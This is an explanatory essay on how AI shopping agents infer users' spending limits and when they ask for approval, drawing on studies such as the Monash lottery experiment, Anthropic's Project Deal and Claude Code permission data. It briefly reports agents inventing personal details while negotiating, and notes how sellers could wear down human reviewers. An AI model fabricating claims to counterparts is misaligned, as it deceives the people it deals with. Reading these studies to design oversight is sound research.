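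Pausing still has drawbacks, because the headphones may sell out and Ana may have told the agent not to bother her. She can deal with this in advance by choosing which of her limits the agent may tighten. If she has asked it to be stricter than her instructions when money is short, it isn't imposing anything on her, at least until she changes her mind.

A tighter spending limit isn't always safer. Suppose Ana has approved up to $900 to renew her home insurance, but the agent lowers the limit to $800 because she has never paid more. If the renewal costs $850, the agent will ask her first, and the policy will lapse if she doesn't see the question in time. The agent won't have used the authority she gave it, but she could lose far more than the $50 above its lower limit.

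Tightening one limit can also loosen another. If the agent lowers Ana's ceiling for headphones to $70 and then buys a pair with poor sound, it has kept to the stricter price limit but committed her to headphones she wouldn't have chosen. The rule works best when she has already picked the exact product and only the price is undecided.

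## The Monash experiment: agents given past choices against agents given instructions

Asking a user what she wants helps only if she can say it. A traveler who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get a nonrefundable ticket with a very long layover because she didn't think to rule one out. Ellis and Huang (2026) use this example in *Should I State or Should I Show?* to introduce their experiment at Monash University in Australia. The experiment compared how well AI agents predicted people's decisions from their past choices and from their written instructions.

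### How the experiment worked

The two economists recruited US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analyzed the results for 267 of them. Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. In one pair, lottery A paid $3.85 with a 25 percent chance and $1.90 otherwise, while lottery B paid either $4.70 or $0.80 with equal chances. B pays 36 cents more on average, but A's worst outcome is better, so the choice depends on how much someone dislikes risk.

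The subjects then wrote a prompt instructing an agent that would later choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their 13 choices while writing, and they had to stay on the page for at least a minute. After that they chose for themselves in 13 new pairs.

For each subject, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. One agent received the subject's first 13 choices, including the lotteries the subject had turned down. The other received only the prompt. Both agents then answered the 13 new questions, and the economists counted how many of each agent's answers matched the subject's.

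A bad prompt could cost a subject money. Everyone received $5 for finishing, plus a bonus from one lottery drawn at random from four sets of 13 decisions: the subject's own, one set from each of the two agents, and another from whichever agent the subject had picked to act for them. When subjects made their last 13 choices, they didn't know these would serve as the benchmark, so they had no reason to make choices that matched their prompts.

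### Choices beat prompts by a little

The agent with the choices matched 74 percent of later decisions, and the agent with the prompt matched 71 percent. Ellis and Huang also tested an agent that knew nothing about the subject, a prompt that Claude wrote after reading the subject's choices, and a standard economic model of risk-taking fitted to the same choices.

| Basis for the prediction | Later decisions matched |
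|---|---|
| No information about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |
| Economic model fitted to the choices | 75% |

An agent with no information can do fairly well because some of the questions are easy. In one pair, lottery B offers both higher prizes and a better chance of the top one, and nearly everyone takes it. The uninformed agent gets about 8.5 of the 13 questions right. An agent given a prompt gets about 0.8 more right, and an agent given past choices gets about 0.4 more than that. The gap between choices and prompts is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). It appeared for both easy and hard questions, though the evidence was weaker for the hard ones.

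An agent given just two well-selected choices did as well as one given the subject's prompt. An agent may learn much less from the first two orders in a shopping history, since nobody selected them to be informative.

The result also held when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Agents given past choices matched about 74 percent of decisions, and agents given prompts matched 72 percent. When an agent received both and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the written instructions. If Ana tells her agent to stop at $80 but her order history contains a $120 purchase, whether it follows the limit or the history shouldn't depend on the model it runs on. A developer can make sure of this by making her instruction a fixed rule.

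### People describe their own preferences poorly

Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the prompts themselves. When they gave each prompt to an agent and had it predict the 13 choices the subject had been looking at while writing, it got only 70 percent right. Some misses may have been unavoidable, because a person who chooses inconsistently can't sum up every choice in a simple rule. But better descriptions were possible. When Claude received the same choices and the same writing task, its prompts matched 80 percent of the choices. Claude's prompts also did better than the subjects' own on the new questions, and their 73 percent was statistically indistinguishable from the result for agents given the choices.

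The subjects' prompts averaged 239 characters, about the length of two or three sentences, while Claude's averaged 1,546. Subjects tended to use words such as "highest" and "chance", and Claude tended to use "expected" and "value". The closer a subject's prompt was in meaning to Claude's, the smaller the gap between the two agents. The subjects' prompts may have fallen short partly from lack of effort rather than lack of ability. Subjects earned about $12 in total, and someone explaining how to invest their savings might write more.

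This is good evidence for letting agents learn from behavior. The subjects left useful information out of their instructions even though they had money at stake and a record of their own choices on the screen, which is more help than most people have when they type an instruction to a shopping agent.

People also have trouble connecting general priorities to particular cases. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities mattered to them in an AI model's responses, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. People who said a quality mattered did favor models that others considered strong on it. But they didn't favor responses that scored higher on text features meant to measure that quality, though the measures may have been poor. Even so, an agent told "I care about good value" must similarly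 work out what that means for a particular pair of headphones.

A price limit is easier to state than an attitude to risk. Ana can say "$80", and the agent doesn't have to interpret it. She would find it harder to say how much more she would pay for longer battery life, or how long a delay she would accept to save $10. The experiment is therefore more relevant to these trade-offs than to price limits.

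### Who gained most from choice data

Results varied widely between people. The agent given past choices did better for 46 percent of subjects, the agent given a prompt did better for a little over a quarter, and the two tied for the rest. The agent given past choices had its largest advantage among people who often showed Allais-type patterns.

One of the experiment's pairs offered $3 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $4. Another offered a 25 percent chance of $3 or a 20 percent chance of $4, which is the same choice with both chances divided by four. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, assumes that people weight the value *u* of each prize by its probability. If getting nothing has a value of zero, someone who takes the certain $3 must have

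*u*($3) > 0.8 × *u*($4)

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × *u*($3) > 0.2 × *u*($4)

So the same person should also prefer the 25 percent chance of $3. Yet people often take the certain $3 in one pair and the 20 percent chance of $4 in the other. Allais-type patterns are reversals of this kind.

Each subject had four chances to show such a reversal. A quarter of the subjects never did, and 23 percent did so three or four times. For people with no reversals, Ellis and Huang estimate match rates of about 78 percent from choices and 77 percent from prompts. For people with all four, the rates fall to 67 and 61 percent. The evidence that the gap widens as reversals increase is marginal for Claude and much stronger for GPT-5.4, where the estimated gap reaches about 10 percentage points for people with four reversals.

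A plausible explanation is that people give a simple rule in their prompts, such as "take the safer option", but their choices include exceptions that they don't notice or can't explain.

### Picking the better agent

Before the new questions, each subject chose which agent would act for them in one of the four bonus sets. Sixty-one percent picked the agent given their past choices. Later, Ellis and Huang paid subjects for correctly guessing how many questions each agent would get right. Based on these guesses, 82 percent had picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other.

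Subjects often misjudged which agent would do better. When one agent did better, only 56 percent of subjects had picked it, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.133). Those who picked the agent given instructions expected it to do better on average, but the agent given past choices did. Those who picked the agent given past choices were right on average but greatly overestimated the difference. When subjects explained their decision, 76 percent mentioned the AI's abilities, but only 49 percent mentioned their own ability to communicate what they wanted.

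The 56 percent figure may understate people's ability to pick the better agent. The two agents gave different answers to only about a quarter of the questions, or three or four per subject, so luck must often have decided which one did better, and even someone with excellent self-knowledge could easily have picked the wrong one. Subjects' overestimates of the average gap between the agents are better evidence that they misunderstood how the agents would perform.

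Developers of a shopping app that asks users whether to learn from their history or follow their instructions shouldn't assume that users know which works better, though users may still have the right to decide.

### An agent that copies a bias scores well

The experiment measures how well an agent predicts a subject's next choice, not whether the subject would endorse that choice. Suppose a subject takes the certain $3 in one pair and the 20 percent chance of $4 in the other, but would call this a mistake if she saw the pairs side by side. An agent that repeats the mistake scores higher than one that corrects it. Similarly, if researchers tested Ana's agent on her midnight purchases, it would score better by paying $120 than by stopping at $80.

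Allais-type patterns aren't always mistakes, since a person might value certainty for its own sake and stand by both choices after thinking about them. Ellis and Huang didn't ask subjects whether they stood by their choices, so it is unclear whether choice data was most useful for these people because it captured something they care about or their errors.

Ellis and Huang point out that their use of lotteries also removes present bias and the wish to look good to others, which make purchases hard to interpret. Where those influences are at work, they write, it is hard to evaluate an agent because the person's true preference is unclear. Removing them makes the experiment a clean test of communication, but it leaves out the gym contracts and midnight sales for which the difference between revealed and endorsed preferences matters most.

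The agents also had better data than an order history provides. They saw both options in every choice, whereas Ana's orders show only what she bought, not what she considered and rejected. Subjects made all their choices in one session of about 27 minutes. The new questions closely resembled the old ones, and some were old questions with prizes ten times as large. Instructions might do better when a new decision is less like the old ones. If Ana says she never buys anything secondhand, her agent can apply that to a refrigerator even if she has only ordered headphones.

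### An inference the user could read

Agents given prompts that Claude wrote from past choices matched 73 percent of later decisions, compared with 74 percent for agents given the choices themselves, so putting the inference into words lost almost no accuracy. An agent could therefore combine the two methods by writing down what it has inferred and showing it to the user before acting on it. For example, it could tell Ana that she has paid up to $70 in the afternoon and up to $120 in midnight sales, and ask which limit to follow.

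This would let her reject a pattern that the agent would otherwise copy. If she answers that the midnight purchases don't count and that it should stop at $80, the agent has a limit that the history helped her state. Her task would also be easier than the Monash subjects' task, because correcting a description usually takes less thought than writing one.

Ellis and Huang didn't ask whether subjects recognized themselves in Claude's descriptions or would have approved them. Someone might think a description is wrong even though it predicts her choices well, or approve a flattering one that predicts them badly. The descriptions were also about 250 words long, which is a lot to read before buying headphones, and a version short enough to read on a phone might lose some accuracy.

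### Preferences that change between sessions

The Monash agents predicted choices that people made minutes later. But a shopping agent may rely on purchases from last year, and people's answers can shift within days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and expected benefit from the transplant. They analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session.

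On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6 to 20 percent of the time. They did so more often when the features favored different options. No agent could match every answer from someone this inconsistent, however much it knew about them. If people are similarly inconsistent about lotteries, the 74 percent in the Monash experiment is closer to the best possible score than it looks.

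Keswani and colleagues then trained a separate model on each person's answers. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable. The researchers also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, errors grew with the number of questions between the training and test data in three of the four training sessions. An inferred limit can therefore go out of date even when the agent estimated it correctly, and it does so faster for some people than for others.

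A person's latest choices aren't always the best guide to what they want. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. An agent should follow their later answers in the first case and their earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's often impossible to tell from choices alone which explanation is right for a given person, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

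These were hypothetical moral decisions by people with no medical role, and preferences about headphones may be steadier. But the study lasted only days, and over a year people's incomes and needs change too. An agent could handle both possibilities by dating every limit it infers and checking it with the user after a few months, or sooner if her recent choices no longer fit it.

### Models that answer when the preferences don't

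An agent also has to notice when what it knows about a user doesn't settle a decision. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested this ability in GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B. It gave the models people's rankings of various items and asked questions about them. The rankings determined the answers to some questions but not others.

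Suppose Ana ranks headphones above a speaker, a speaker above a keyboard, and a keyboard above a cable. Her ranking doesn't determine whether she would rather have the headphones and the cable or the speaker and the keyboard, because she prefers the headphones to both items in the second bundle but prefers both of those to the cable. On questions like this, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when it was the only item in its bundle and the other bundle had 20. Only a few responses mentioned that this choice relied on an assumption.

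Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped on some tasks. But on one of them, it led the Claude model to choose that answer even when the preferences were enough to decide. A shopping agent that did this would keep asking Ana about things she had already told it. Telling the models not to make assumptions didn't reliably solve the problem either.

When the models could write and run code, they stopped making mistakes on long lists that had an answer. But they were wrong every time on bundle comparisons that had no answer, because they wrote their assumption into the program. An agent that calculates Ana's limit with a script could make the same kind of error. The script might return $95, the midpoint of her range, which would look like a measurement even though nothing in her record supports it over $80.

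Hosseini and colleagues tested rankings rather than spending limits, and companies have released stronger models since. The experiment also can't show whether an agent can detect when it is guessing, because the agents had to choose A or B on all 13 questions. A shopping agent could also tell Ana that her past purchases don't settle whether to pay $110, and ask her.

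## Anthropic's Project Deal: trades closed without the owner's sign-off

The Monash agents chose between lotteries without having to bargain with anyone. In December 2025, Anthropic gave agents the harder job of buying and selling employees' belongings by haggling with each other. The trading ran for one week at its San Francisco office, and no agent asked its user before closing a deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, published in April 2026, reports what the agents traded and how the employees felt about it.

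### How the market worked

Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agents should negotiate. Anthropic used the answers to write instructions for each person's agent and gave every agent $100 to spend. After the experiment, each employee received a gift card worth $100 plus the value of what their agent had sold, minus the value of what it had bought.

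The agents traded on the company's Slack. They took turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once trading began, the employees couldn't step in. They had volunteered to let agents trade for them, so they had approved the method but not the individual deals. In a footnote, Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should operate this way in the real world.

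Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted, and its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. The employees didn't learn which run counted until they had answered a survey about all four, and they then met to hand over the goods.

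### What the agents knew and what they had to guess

The employees stated what they were selling, their asking prices, the lowest prices they would accept and what they would pay for things they wanted. For many trades, the agents therefore didn't need to infer limits from past purchases. This makes the experiment a better test of closing trades without the owner's confirmation than of inferring the owner's limits.

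But a short interview couldn't cover all of the more than 500 listed items. The agents had to guess which ones their users would like, how much a worn tire mattered, and whether one $60 purchase was worth giving up three at $20.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel published in September, measured how accurate such guesses are. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and ranked ten books. Their agents ranked the same books and agreed with them on the order of 61 percent of pairs. That is about 27 of the 45 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 by random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about people, not because they traded badly.

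Agents sometimes filled the gaps with made-up details. In Project Deal, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, and one agent explained its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a human chatting online. The invention did no harm, but an agent that falsely told a seller its user needed a bike by Friday could raise the price the user pays.

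### The second snowboard

One agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic says a person probably wouldn't have bought it twice, but found it uncanny to see Claude "stumble onto such an accurate model of someone's preferences". With 69 people and hundreds of items, one match could easily be luck.

His first purchase is good evidence that he prefers this snowboard to others, but even perfect knowledge of his taste wouldn't show what a second one is worth to him when he already has the first. Suppose the first board is worth $200 to him and a spare is worth $20. If the agent values the spare at $200 and pays $90 for it, it calculates a gain of $110, but he actually loses $70.

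A price limit wouldn't have prevented this. He might endorse a $200 limit for a snowboard, and $90 is well under that, but he would be thinking of a snowboard he didn't already have. Ana's order history likewise doesn't show whether she needs another pair of headphones.

Confirmation is well suited to catching this kind of mistake. Provided he read the message, the user would only have needed to see the name of the snowboard to notice it, without reflecting on his values or working out a fair price.

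Another purchase looked stranger but was better authorized. An employee named Mikaela told her agent it could buy itself one gift for under $5, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. She probably hadn't thought of ping-pong balls, but she had approved the price limit and the agent's freedom to choose.

### What people's satisfaction says about the deals

The employees were broadly satisfied. On a seven-point scale where either end meant a deal was unfair to one side, their ratings of individual deals averaged close to the midpoint of 4. Most said they would take part again, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. A company could be tempted to treat such answers as approval after the fact and stop asking for approval beforehand.

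In Project Deal, where agents closed trades without their owners' sign-off, Opus agents got better prices on average than Haiku agents. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one run, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38 in another. Across the 44 items that Opus sold in one run with both models and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus also paid about $2.45 less than Haiku when buying the same item, in a market where the average price was $20.05. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the sellers who did so.

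People's ratings barely reflected the gap. The average fairness score was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run.

These numbers don't prove that nobody noticed. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. The fairness average could also hide complaints. If the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, a Haiku user's overpriced purchases and underpriced sales would pull the average in opposite directions. But the employees saw their results from all four runs, so they had a better chance of spotting a bad price than an ordinary customer, who sees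 only one.

Some of them may also have cared little about the money. One participant told Claude that it was important to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", since the buyers would be coworkers. By his own standards, selling something a few dollars too cheaply might have been a good result.

Someone who says she is happy to get $38 for a broken bike probably means it. The bike may be worth less than that to her, in which case the deal was within her endorsed limit. But she might be much less happy with the agent if she knew that another one had got $65. Her satisfaction is evidence that $38 was acceptable, but not that it was the best price the agent could have got. If the agent learns from her rating that $38 is a good price, it may accept $38 sooner next time.

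The survey had other limits as a test of endorsement. People answered it before the goods changed hands, so the buyer of the bike hadn't ridden it yet. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished it, and those who didn't may have been less enthusiastic. All the participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered, and they may have minded a bad purchase less because the company had provided the $100.

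Asking later would be more useful. An agent could wait until Ana has used the headphones for a week, show her what other shops were charging on the day of the purchase, and ask whether she would buy them again at the same price. If she says no, the agent learns something about her limit. If she says yes, it has better evidence that she endorses the purchase, though she may still have wanted to be asked first.

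### Telling the other side what you can pay

An employee named Rowan asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent posted that it wanted any kind of bike and had "up to $100" to spend. Another agent offered a folding bike for around $75, and they settled on $65.

The post showed every seller the most Rowan's agent could pay. It may also have overstated what Rowan wanted to pay, because $100 was his budget for the whole market and not necessarily his limit for an old bike. The seller's agent didn't ask for anything near $100, so the post may have done no harm, but a seller with several bikes could have offered Rowan a more expensive one.

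*Who Should Know What?* (2026), which sets up bargaining games between AI agents, uses the standard way of scoring a deal. If the item costs the seller *c* and is worth *v* to the buyer, a sale at price *p* gives

seller's gain = *p* − *c*

buyer's gain = *v* − *p*

Any price between *c* and *v* leaves both better off, but each extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. A seller who knows *v* can hold out for a price just below it, so the buyer has reason to hide that limit even from a completely honest seller.

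In a test from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent is selling a 2019 Honda Civic for a user who is asking $15,000 and would accept $12,000. The user tells the agent not to reveal the minimum, or even that there is one, and the buyer promptly asks for the lowest acceptable price. The user also says that $12,000 would be very disappointing and that the agent should accept it only from a clearly serious buyer who has walked away from other options. An agent that immediately accepted $12,000 would respect the minimum but ignore those conditions.

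### How a shopper's questions reveal a budget

An agent can reveal a user's spending limit even if nobody has told it the limit. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one AI agent shop for wireless headphones and another act as the sales assistant. The five pairs on offer were priced from about $50 to $400. Some buyer agents got a maximum budget, from $50 to $500, and strict orders to keep it confidential. Others got no budget, only a description of a customer, such as a graduate student for whom every dollar mattered or an audiophile who had spent thousands on a home listening setup. The researchers had assigned each description a target figure for what such a person would pay, but the agents never saw it.

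A separate agent then read each conversation and, as a seller might, estimated the most the buyer would pay. Alavi and Nozari ran 60 conversations for each combination of budget and description, or 720 in total.

| Budget or target | Average estimate, customer description | Average estimate, secret budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
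| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

With descriptions, the estimate rose by about $1.00 for every extra dollar in the target, compared with only 21 cents with secret budgets. Even with descriptions, the estimates for individual shoppers were rough. Only 58 percent fell within 25 percent of the target, and the estimate for the graduate student was far too high.

The information came partly from how the agents shopped. An agent acting for the student questioned whether better noise cancellation was worth another $40, while one acting for the audiophile asked about technical details and didn't object to a $400 pair. When Alavi and Nozari removed jobs, hobbies, possessions and references to money from the conversations, the estimate still rose by 93 cents per dollar. In another test, they rewrote the descriptions to remove all financial language, and the estimate rose by 85 cents.

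However, the experiment measured whether one agent could infer the spending level that a description suggested to another, not a real person's limit. A real graduate student might happily pay $300 for headphones and save on something else. Every agent also used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which may have made the spending level easier to infer. Different descriptions written for the same $300 target produced average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. The sales assistant didn't use the estimates to set prices, so the experiment doesn't show how much a buyer would lose.

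Alavi and Nozari conclude that instructions to the agent can't prevent this kind of leak, because the leak comes from the agent doing its job well. That goes further than their evidence, since they didn't test an agent that knew the customer's description but was told to shop like someone with an average budget. Such an agent might hide more, though it might also ask less useful questions.

Their more practical suggestion is to put an intermediary between the customer's description and the seller. One agent could read Ana's history and choose the headphones, and a second could negotiate knowing only which model to buy and the price limit she had approved. The results for secret budgets suggest that the second agent would reveal less. But the first would have to get the choice right, because the second couldn't tell whether a substitute offered by the seller would suit her.

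### Paying too much within the limit

A ceiling that is too high can cost Ana money even when she would endorse the final price. Suppose a seller would accept anything above $30 for a pair of headphones. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that bargaining ends halfway between the seller's minimum and the ceiling that Ana's agent is using. With her endorsed limit of $80, the price is

$30 + ½ × ($80 − $30) = $55

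With the $120 limit inferred from her midnight purchase, it is

$30 + ½ × ($120 − $30) = $75

Ana pays $20 more for the same headphones. Checking the price against her endorsed limit would not reveal the problem, since $75 is less than $80, and she would probably say she was satisfied. Under this rule, any inferred ceiling above $80 and up to $130 makes her overpay while the price stays within her endorsed limit.

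The halfway rule assumes that the ceiling affects the bargaining. An agent that always pushed for the lowest price, revealed nothing and used the ceiling only to decide when to walk away would pay the same in both cases. Real agents have not bargained this way. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate over real products and told the buyer agents to get the lowest price they could. Budgets ranged from below the wholesale price to 20 percent above retail. The average discount shrank as the budget grew, and was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest.

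Part of that gap is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. But Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with larger budgets tended to accept an offer as soon as it was affordable. Some told the seller their budget, and the price then rose toward it until they paid more than retail. The more capable models in the study avoided paying above retail, and companies have released much stronger models since.

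Setting the ceiling too low is risky. If Ana's agent used a ceiling of $50, the halfway rule would get her the headphones for $40. But if the seller needed at least $60, there would be no deal, even though any price between $60 and $80 would have left both better off.

Ana could avoid the choice by approving a target price and a maximum price. The agent could suggest the target based on the cheapest pairs she has bought and current prices elsewhere. If it guessed too low, it might waste a few messages before raising its offer. The $120 she once paid at midnight would not affect either number.

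## Permission prompts in Claude Code: how well people check what they approve

A confirmation message would have prevented the purchase of a second snowboard only if the user had read it. The best evidence on how carefully people read such messages comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before most of these actions. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several paid plans to auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with data on how people had been answering the prompts.

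### What users approve

Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting it, and users rejected 39 percent of those plans.

Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and a 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The settings people chose are better evidence of how carefully they check. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

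To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that testers had approved. Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have blocked 943, six more than the check alone.

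The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain part of the drop.

Programmers describe the same habit in themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. About a third of those surveyed said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and about a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar.

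Prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they often show a command without its effects, so a request to run a short script looks routine whatever the script contains. A purchase is easier to describe. Ana can see what will happen if she approves "Buy these headphones for $110?", but she can't learn from the prompt whether she would still want them the next morning.

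### From dangerous commands to unwanted purchases

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving a bad command. Someone spending her own money might check more carefully. Anthropic also designed the test and chose which results to publish, and it had a product change to justify. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

People are inattentive outside coding too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research in which few people paid attention to the permission screens that appear when they install an app. A bad purchase can also be harder to recognize than a dangerous command. Almost nobody wants to delete a production database, but $110 is a sensible price for headphones unless you know that the buyer's limit is $80. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched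 eight people review AI agents' work. Some missed errors in a hotel booking, where it wasn't clear what counted as an error. For example, one agent had picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a more encouraging result. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of the unrequested ones, and about two thirds of these participants refused each purchase.

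These participants saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, which may explain why they did much better than Anthropic's testers. They weren't spending real money, though. Approving the insurance wasn't necessarily a mistake, since some people may have been glad of the suggestion.

### When asking is worth the interruption

Suppose an agent has inferred a limit and is about to buy. The limit is wrong with probability *q*, and a wrong limit costs the user *L*. If the agent buys without asking, the expected loss is *q* × *L*. If it asks, the user catches a mistake with probability *d* and spends *c* worth of attention, so the expected cost is

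*q* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + *c*

Asking is cheaper when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose *q* is 0.2 and *L* is $30, the amount by which a $110 purchase exceeds Ana's limit. The saving from asking, before subtracting the cost of her attention, depends on how often she notices a mistake.

| Detection rate | Saving per question |
|---|---|
| 80%, a careful user | $4.80 |
| 66%, unrequested purchases in Yan's study | $3.97 |
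| 17%, coding testers early in a session | $1.02 |
| 13.6%, all coding testers | $0.82 |
| 5%, coding testers after 50 or more prompts | $0.30 |

If Ana values the attention a question takes at $1, asking is clearly worthwhile for a careful user but not for someone as inattentive as the average tester. The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how often inferred spending limits are wrong and the detection rates come from other tasks.

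Answering time is a small part of the cost of a question. Yan's participants spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or eight seconds each. At $20 an hour, eight seconds is worth about four cents. The damage to later decisions may be greater. Suppose 50 questions about minor purchases lower Ana's detection rate from 17 to 5 percent just before the agent asks about a laptop, where a wrong limit would cost her $300. With the same *q*, the value of asking about the laptop falls from $10.20 to $3. That $7.20 loss adds about 14 cents to the cost of each of the 50 earlier questions.

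One way to protect a user's attention is to limit how many questions an agent asks. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives shopping agents a maximum number of optional questions and tells them to use them "where the answer changes the purchase."

The formula also assumes a user never rejects a good deal by mistake. If Ana wrongly turns down 5 percent of good deals and loses $10 each time, asking costs her another 40 cents (0.8 × 0.05 × $10), which cancels about half of the 82 cents.

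The timing of a question also affects the detection rate. If the agent asks Ana at midnight, beside a countdown clock, she may read every word and still approve. The agent would do better to ask at breakfast, if the seller will hold the offer.

The formula leaves out any value in being asked. If Ana has a right to make the decision herself, asking her can matter even when it catches no mistakes, and the law may require her approval however inconvenient it is to ask. But her right to decide is a reason to ask only if she actually decides, and approving by reflex barely counts as deciding.

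### Every purchase, one limit or only the exceptions

An agent could ask Ana to approve every purchase, approve a limit once, or approve only deals that cost more than she has paid when calm. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often limit the choice to repeated prompts or an automated reviewer that users barely control.

Suppose Ana's agent makes 100 purchases a year. Ninety are at prices she has often paid calmly, and 2 percent of those are mistakes. The other ten are at higher prices, and half of those are mistakes. In total, the agent makes 6.8 mistakes a year, each costing $30. If it asks about all 100 purchases and Ana catches 13.6 percent of the mistakes, she prevents 0.92 of them and saves about $28. If it asks only about the ten expensive purchases and she catches 17 percent because she sees fewer prompts, she prevents 0.85 and saves $25.50. If we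 value the attention she gives each question at 50 cents, the total is $50 in the first case and $5 in the second.

A dishonest seller can also exploit a requirement that the user approve every purchase. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on anticipating attacks designed to wear reviewers down. A seller could send Ana's agent a string of small changes to color, packaging and delivery, each needing her approval, and then raise the price in the hope that she has stopped checking.

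A limit doesn't depend on Ana noticing anything at the time of sale. If she approves limits that exclude the ten expensive purchases, the agent avoids the five mistakes among them but also misses the five good purchases, unless she raises a limit. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) recommends a hard spending ceiling instead of an alert after the money is spent. A simple program can enforce this ceiling by comparing two numbers, which is more reliable than a tired user or a second AI model.

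However, people may not set useful limits when given the chance. Before the day began, another group in Yan's study chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. For spending money, 31 of 35 participants chose "ask", which postponed the decision. When the agent asked about the insurance and the lounge pass, 61 percent approved each. This group blocked only about 40 percent of unrequested actions, compared with 60 percent in the group that reviewed each action individually, yet it didn't report feeling reliably less in control.

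Yan's rules had no amounts, so participants couldn't say "allow up to $20". That may be why so many chose "ask". To get a limit from Ana, an agent should ask her for a number.

A user who sets a price ceiling may only be ruling out higher prices, and may still want to be asked before the agent buys something below it. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people to play shoppers with a stated price ceiling and say how far an agent could go without checking. In the most favorable cases, the clothes or hotel suited the shopper, the price was normal and the purchase was refundable. Participants still withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers, and in most of those they wanted the agent to confirm first. People deciding about their own money might answer differently.

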